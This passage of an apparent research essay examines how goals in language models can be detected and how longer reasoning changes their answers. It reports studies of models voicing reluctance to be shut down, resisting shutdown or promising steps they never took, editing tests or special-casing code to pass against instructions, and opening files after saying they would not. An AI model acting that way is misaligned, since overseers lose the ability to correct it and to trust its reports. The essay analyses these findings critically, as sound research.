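The maps decoded by the probe may help explain the model's mistakes. If a model goes the wrong way because its map puts the goal in the wrong place, it can still be pursuing the goal. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Some of that agreement must be coincidence, since in open space two of the four moves often lead toward a target. And if the model acted on the decoded map, the map should predict its moves better than the real grid does. It did slightly worse, with about 83% of moves being the best available on the map and 87% on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to forcing the probe to pick one square for the goal and one for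 the agent. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did, though having more candidates also makes a match easier.

### Whether a decoded goal location is a goal

A model can encode the marked square's position without having the goal of reaching it. A model whose goal was to avoid the square would also need to encode its position, and a probe might find that just as easily. The same probes also decoded walls, which nobody thinks the model was trying to reach. On the representational account, what a network encodes counts as its goal only if it guides the network's choices.

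Arghal and colleagues tested this by activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a network into another. They made pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the goal or the agent, so that the best moves in one grid were all wrong in the other. Copying the activations that encode the goal's position should make the model choose the move suited to the other grid. Copying activations at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, even at the places in the text where the probes had worked. Copying them at every layer at once did change it.

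Replacing the activations in every layer at the tokens that describe the grid is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, so the result tells us little about where a goal might be. The failures at single layers don't prove that the decoded position is irrelevant, because the network may keep the information in several layers and the unchanged copies may override the changed one. So far, the probes show that the model has information about the goal, but not whether it acts on the particular activations that they read.

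The evaluator's score in best-of-n easily passes this kind of test. The reward-seeking study is an intermediate case because its interventions reliably changed behaviour but did not show where in the network the relevant beliefs were.

A further experiment could separate the position of the goal from the aim of reaching it by keeping the same grid but telling the model to stay away from the marked square. Anything that a probe still read in the same way would be information about the square. Anything that changed with the instruction would be a better candidate for a goal, especially if altering it also altered the model's moves.

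The useless key, which the model collected in 17% of runs, would be a good subject for such work. In another set of grids, two routes to the target were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67% of the time, although an indifferent agent would presumably take each route about half the time. So the key seems to attract the model even when collecting it isn't a mistake. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress, as in many games. Their map probe had no category for keys, so it couldn't show whether the network treated the key as something to reach.

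### Reading a task from the weights

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that networks encode goals in a readable form. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clouds of points, but the clouds' positions and spreads differed between tasks. They then tested whether a classifier could tell from a network's raw weights which task the network had learned. Neither linear nor nonlinear classifiers did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks can achieve the same goal in so many ways that their weights have no common signature.

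They acknowledge that the classifiers may have been unsuited to the job. For example, a network might multiply its input by one weight and then by another. The weights (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both multiply the input by 6, while (2, −3) and (−2, 3) both multiply it by −6. No linear classifier given the weights can separate the first two pairs from the last two, although multiplying the weights in each pair together does. In larger networks, reordering the internal units also leaves the function unchanged, so the same function can have an enormous number of different sets of weights.

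A simple network's weights fully determine how it responds to any input, so any difference between two networks' responses must come from their weights. Running each network on points from both tasks might have shown which task it had learned. But if a network happened to separate both pairs of clouds equally well, no one could tell from its weights or its responses which task it was trained on.

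It's also doubtful that these networks had goals. Each drew a line between two groups of points, with no alternatives to search through and no plan to carry out, so they would not count as optimizers under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. The experiment shows only that a simple reading of raw weights can miss what a network has learned to do, not that goals are never encoded.

The probes on GPT-OSS-20B avoid part of the problem. Arghal and colleagues trained and tested them on activations from a single network, so it didn't matter whether another network would encode the same position differently. But a probe trained on one model may be useless on another.

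Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that something outside an agent may partly determine its goal. A mouse might have learned to search for cheese while aware only that it was searching for something yellow. An astronaut heading for the Evening Star is heading for Venus, whether or not the astronaut knows they are the same. A reward-seeking policy could be similar. If it aims at whatever the grader rewards, a complete reading of its network would show what it believes the grader rewards, but only what the grader actually rewards would determine whether it had succeeded.

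An agent may not need to represent its goal to reach it. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice that found brain activity tracking progress through a task, whatever the goal was. GPT-OSS-20B may do something similar, since probes could estimate its distance from the goal with an average error of about three steps. Researchers might therefore find no representation of the goal in an agent that reliably reaches it.

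## When the budget is the length of the model's own reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often make them reason for longer. The extra text works like a search. The model tries an approach, detects a problem, and goes back to try another. But there may be no separate evaluator that could have its own objective, because the same weights generate the options, evaluate them and determine when to stop.

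In best-of-n, each draft has a score that doesn't depend on how many other drafts there are. A reasoning model may approve of an option and then reject it 300 words later, so its ranking of answers can change as the search goes on. If x is the prompt, z the reasoning text and B the budget, the probability of answer y is

P_B(y | x) = the sum over all z of P_B(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

The weights fix the probability of each answer given the reasoning text. The budget changes which reasoning texts are likely, so it can change the answers even with the same weights.

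### What the four views predict

On the policy view, the model has the same goal however long it reasons, and longer reasoning should make it better at pursuing that goal. But the policy produces both the short answer and the long one, so when they conflict, anyone who holds this view needs a further reason to treat one of them as the better guide to the goal.

A defender of the evaluator view has to find an evaluator inside the network. It could be the model's own judgement of its options, in which case longer reasoning should lead to answers the model rates more highly. It could also be the model's beliefs about the grader that trained it, in which case longer reasoning should make a reward-seeking model better at working out what the grader would reward. Researchers could test this second prediction by repeating, at several reasoning lengths, the experiment with contrasting beliefs about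 graders.

If the objective belongs to the search procedure, how a model uses its reasoning tokens should matter as well as how many it uses. A thousand tokens of backtracking could produce a different answer from a thousand tokens of listing pros and cons. The design-intent view implies that the objective stays the same however long the reasoning runs and that worse answers are malfunctions, but it doesn't predict in which direction the answers will change.

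### Reveals, constructs or adds noise

Suppose a model states one preference after reasoning briefly and another after reasoning at length. The longer reasoning may have revealed an existing goal, perhaps one hidden by a stock reply the model learned in training. It may instead have created the goal, because the model builds on what it has already written, and a remark about feeling reluctant makes further reluctance more likely. Or it may just have added noise, since each step is another chance for error.

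Asking the same question many times helps to separate these readings. If long reasoning reveals a goal, repeated runs should agree more as the reasoning gets longer, even when the question is reworded. If it constructs a goal, each run should settle on an answer, but that answer may depend on what the model wrote early on. If it only adds noise, the answers should scatter. However, a model that constructs the same goal every time would look as if it were revealing one.

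### Answers about being turned off

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, gave reasoning models a multiple-choice questionnaire about shutdown. In one question, the model's developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model, which must say whether it is okay with that. As reasoning got longer, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that expressed willingness to be turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share of OpenAI o3's answers that expressed no wish to survive rose from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1's stayed at about 71% to 72%.

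Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation when it did no reasoning, but with a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens it often described a reluctance to stop existing, in increasingly emotional language. The longer reasoning could have led it from a stock denial to a real preference, or the emotional text it had already written could have led it to write more in the same mood. Sonnet 4 often questioned whether the preference was real or simulated.

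This result calls for some caution. Gema and colleagues ran 15 safety tasks and focused on this one because its trends were clear, while most of the others were flat or noisy. For Claude, they also set the budget partly through the prompt, with phrases such as "think harder" and "ultrathink", so the wording changed along with the length. o3 moved in the opposite direction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning generally reveals a hidden wish to survive.

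Longer reasoning can also shift answers systematically without any apparent change of goal. In another task from the same paper, Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were the best predictor, but as its reasoning got longer, Opus 4 relied less on them and more on sleep and stress, which made its predictions worse. This problem largely went away when it was shown example students and their grades. Presumably its objective, if it had one, was accurate prediction throughout, and the longer reasoning led it to a worse theory of what predicts grades. Longer reasoning may similarly have led Sonnet 4 to a theory about its own feelings.

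### Splitting errors into bias and variance

The noise reading gets its best support from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, who asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by being inconsistent. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose a model answers a yes/no question correctly with probability p, and we count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The average squared error is 1 − p, which splits into a bias² of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). (For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on KL divergence, but the squared-error version gave similar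 results.)

A figure like 47% doesn't show how consistently a model answers each question. A model could agree to be turned off on 47% of the questions every time and refuse on the rest every time. All its departures from full willingness would be bias, and its error-incoherence would be 0. Another model could agree 47% of the time on every question, for an error-incoherence of 0.47. The first seems to have settled views, at least about particular wordings, while the second answers almost at random. In one example from Hägele and colleagues, Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every sample to a question about being disconnected, which looks more like the second model.

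In at least 30 samples per question from Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, error-incoherence rose with average reasoning length on science and safety questions, and with the number of actions on coding tasks. Harder questions take longer, so a second comparison used long and short runs on the same question. Runs longer than the median were substantially more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

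But nobody assigned those lengths, so a run may be long because the model was already struggling with the problem. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget themselves, accuracy on the science questions improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short runs. So we have good evidence that long runs are inconsistent, but little evidence that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency.

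These results fit the prediction that how a model uses its computation matters. Averaging several independent answers from o4-mini gave a third pattern, reducing variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers without changing the bias. In best-of-n, by contrast, a very large budget makes the outputs more uniform, even if all of them are overrated.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each network then had to continue from its own previous steps. Error-incoherence rose as the steps accumulated, and bias fell much faster than variance as the networks got larger. The larger networks seem to have learned the objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. This is a clear case of a system pursuing a roughly correct aim poorly, although the aim was unusually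 easy to identify because the networks were copying one known objective.

The researchers say that none of these tasks had a seriously flawed training objective. If one did, they would expect the resulting bias to dominate as models became more capable. Their results are therefore not evidence that a model trained on a bad grader would fail at random.

### Whether reasoning makes preferences more consistent

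Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, found that reasoning usually makes a model's preferences more consistent, which would be unexpected if reasoning mostly added noise. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement ordered from least to most desirable. A ladder about debt, for instance, would run from the most crushing debt to the mildest. They compared every version with 30 fixed statements, asking the model 20 times per pair which it preferred. Each combination of a ladder and a fixed statement produces a curve of seven win rates, and the curve passes if the rate never falls as the versions become more desirable.

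| Model | Curves passed without reasoning | Curves passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

With reasoning, the small Nano model did better than the full-size GPT-5.4 did without it. GLM-4.5 is the exception, as its score fell by almost nine points with reasoning.

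Ajayi and colleagues argue that reasoning brings out structure already in the model. If reasoning were constructing coherence, they say, the gains should be largest where coherence is lowest. Instead, GPT-5.4 went from 56% to 90% on statements about life and species, where it was already fairly consistent, and only from 7% to 10% on religion. However, the religion category has just one ladder, or 30 curves, so its gain is about one extra curve. Across the three GPT-5.4 models, the gain was largest for Nano, which started with the lowest score, so by the researchers' own test that comparison favors construction.

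The scores may also have risen because reasoning made the models' answers steadier without changing their preferences. One small dip is enough to fail a curve, so a model with steadier answers passes more often. A completely flat curve also passes, and in all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning reduced the share of curves with a statistically clear upward trend, from 86.1% to 76.8% for Nano. Some of the new passes may therefore come from a model that gives the same answer however bad the debt is. The prompts also differed, since only the version with reasoning told the model to take its time. I think the results count against the idea that reasoning generally adds noise, but they don't show whether the steadier preferences existed before the model reasoned.

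### A drift toward honesty

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty has a downside, such as losing a raise by admitting that a teammate did the work. The models either answered at once or first reasoned for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences. They favored honesty about 80% of the time when they answered at once, and generally more often the longer they reasoned. Gemini 3 Flash also favored honesty more often when it reasoned first, but how long it reasoned made almost no difference.

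To check whether the models chose honesty because they had thought of good arguments for it, the researchers cut each reasoning text just before it revealed the decision and had another model predict the ending. It correctly predicted about 97% of the honest recommendations but only about 53% of the deceptive ones. So nearly half of the deceptive recommendations followed reasoning that looked as if it would end honestly.

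Deceptive answers also flipped more often than honest ones when the researchers reworded the question, sampled a new answer or added random noise to the network's activations. The researchers concluded that deceptive answers occupy smaller, less stable regions of the network's internal space, so that almost any shift within that space tends to lead to an honest answer.

Suppose that with each sentence, a model leaning toward honesty has a 2% chance of switching to deception, and a model leaning toward deception has an 8% chance of switching back. If 60% of runs start out honest, the honest share rises to 67% after 4 sentences, 76% after 16 and 80% after 64. This rise comes entirely from random switches that are more likely in one direction than the other, even though it is smooth and looks purposeful.

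This makes "reveals" and "adds noise" harder to distinguish, because lopsided noise can reveal a stable tendency. On the behavioural account, that tendency may well be a goal, since it predicts the answers. The representational account requires more than a tendency, since a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley has no goal of getting there. In the grid-world study by Arghal and colleagues, reasoning changed what probes could read from the network, but that didn't show whether the goal had changed.

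### Why stated preferences are weak evidence

Most of these experiments measure what models say they prefer or recommend, which can differ greatly from what they do. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, first asked models whether they would take improper shortcuts, and GPT-5.6 never said yes. They then gave it coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, and told it to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. It cheated in 86% of attempts, either by editing the tests or by writing code that handled the contradictory case specially.

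The cheating doesn't settle which objective GPT-5.6 was pursuing either. In a follow-up with seven models, the researchers added a sentence saying the specification takes priority over the tests, and none of the models cheated in 280 attempts. A model whose overriding objective was to pass the tests would presumably have cheated anyway. The earlier cheating may have reflected a guess about which of two conflicting instructions mattered more.

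There is a similar gap between what models say and do about shutdown. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) put 15 models in charge of decisions about themselves, such as whether to shut down or hand their work to a replacement, and recorded which tools they used. The models resisted in 26.4% of episodes. In 35% of those cases, the model promised to take the necessary step and never did. On a questionnaire, many of these promises would probably have counted as willingness.

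An AI system can resist shutdown for reasons other than survival. When a user asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory, the agent resisted in 10% of episodes. When the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of some notes, it resisted in 54%. An observer who saw only the second case could easily mistake concern about the clinic for a wish to survive.

Even a model's written reasoning can mislead us about what it will do. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a protein-design task as a test of its abilities and left a colleague's designs where it could find them. After seven failed attempts, the model wrote that it shouldn't look at the colleague's work, then opened the file in its next action. A longer reasoning budget that only added more sentences like that one would not have helped us predict what the model would do.

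### Agents given more time to reason

Better evidence would come from giving an agent the same task at several reasoning levels and recording what it tries to achieve. Several studies come close. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), agents tried to improve how AI models learn. At low effort they mostly adjusted budgets and settings, while at high effort they replaced learning rules and changed the models' training objectives (not the agents' own objectives). In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026), agents at higher effort devoted less of their reasoning to drawing conclusions and more to looking things up, checking and recovering from mistakes.

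So more reasoning changes what agents do, not only how well they do it. But these are changes in method, and a person whose goal hasn't changed may also check more carefully when given more time.

More effort can also make a model do worse on some questions. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that a model called Inkling solved a net 16 more questions at medium effort than at low, but failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at low effort. Chance could explain some of these failures, since a model that solves a question 30% of the time will fail four attempts in a row about 24% of the time.

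A system can again have a separate evaluator when engineers put a reasoning agent inside a larger search. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents revise large programs over many steps, guided by visible tests, and then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. More steps didn't eliminate the gap, and the worst gaps often grew. This resembles best-of-n with a faulty evaluator, although a program can also fail hidden tests because the agent lacks the skill to make the program's parts work together.

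The study closest to what we need is Xu and Wu's *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026). They gave office tasks to two versions of GPT-5.6, with a completion target that the agent could reach only by using a forbidden tool. The agents never used the tool in 840 runs, split evenly between a lower and a higher reasoning level. In this study, more reasoning didn't lead them to put the target above the rules.

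The test was less demanding than the total of 840 runs suggests, because in only 30 of them did the agent still have a reason to use the forbidden tool when it learned that the tool would count toward the target. Of those 30 runs, 28 were at the high level, and the two at the low level are too few for a comparison. The rules were also explicit, and a rate of zero at both levels can't reveal a small difference in the agents' inclinations.

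Ozer and Nti's coding tasks would be a better place to vary the reasoning level, because a cheating rate of 86% leaves plenty of room for change. If longer reasoning reduced cheating only when the instructions were ambiguous, the model would probably be getting better at working out what the user wanted. If it led to cheating even after the user had said the specification takes priority, it would be more plausible that the model's objective had changed.
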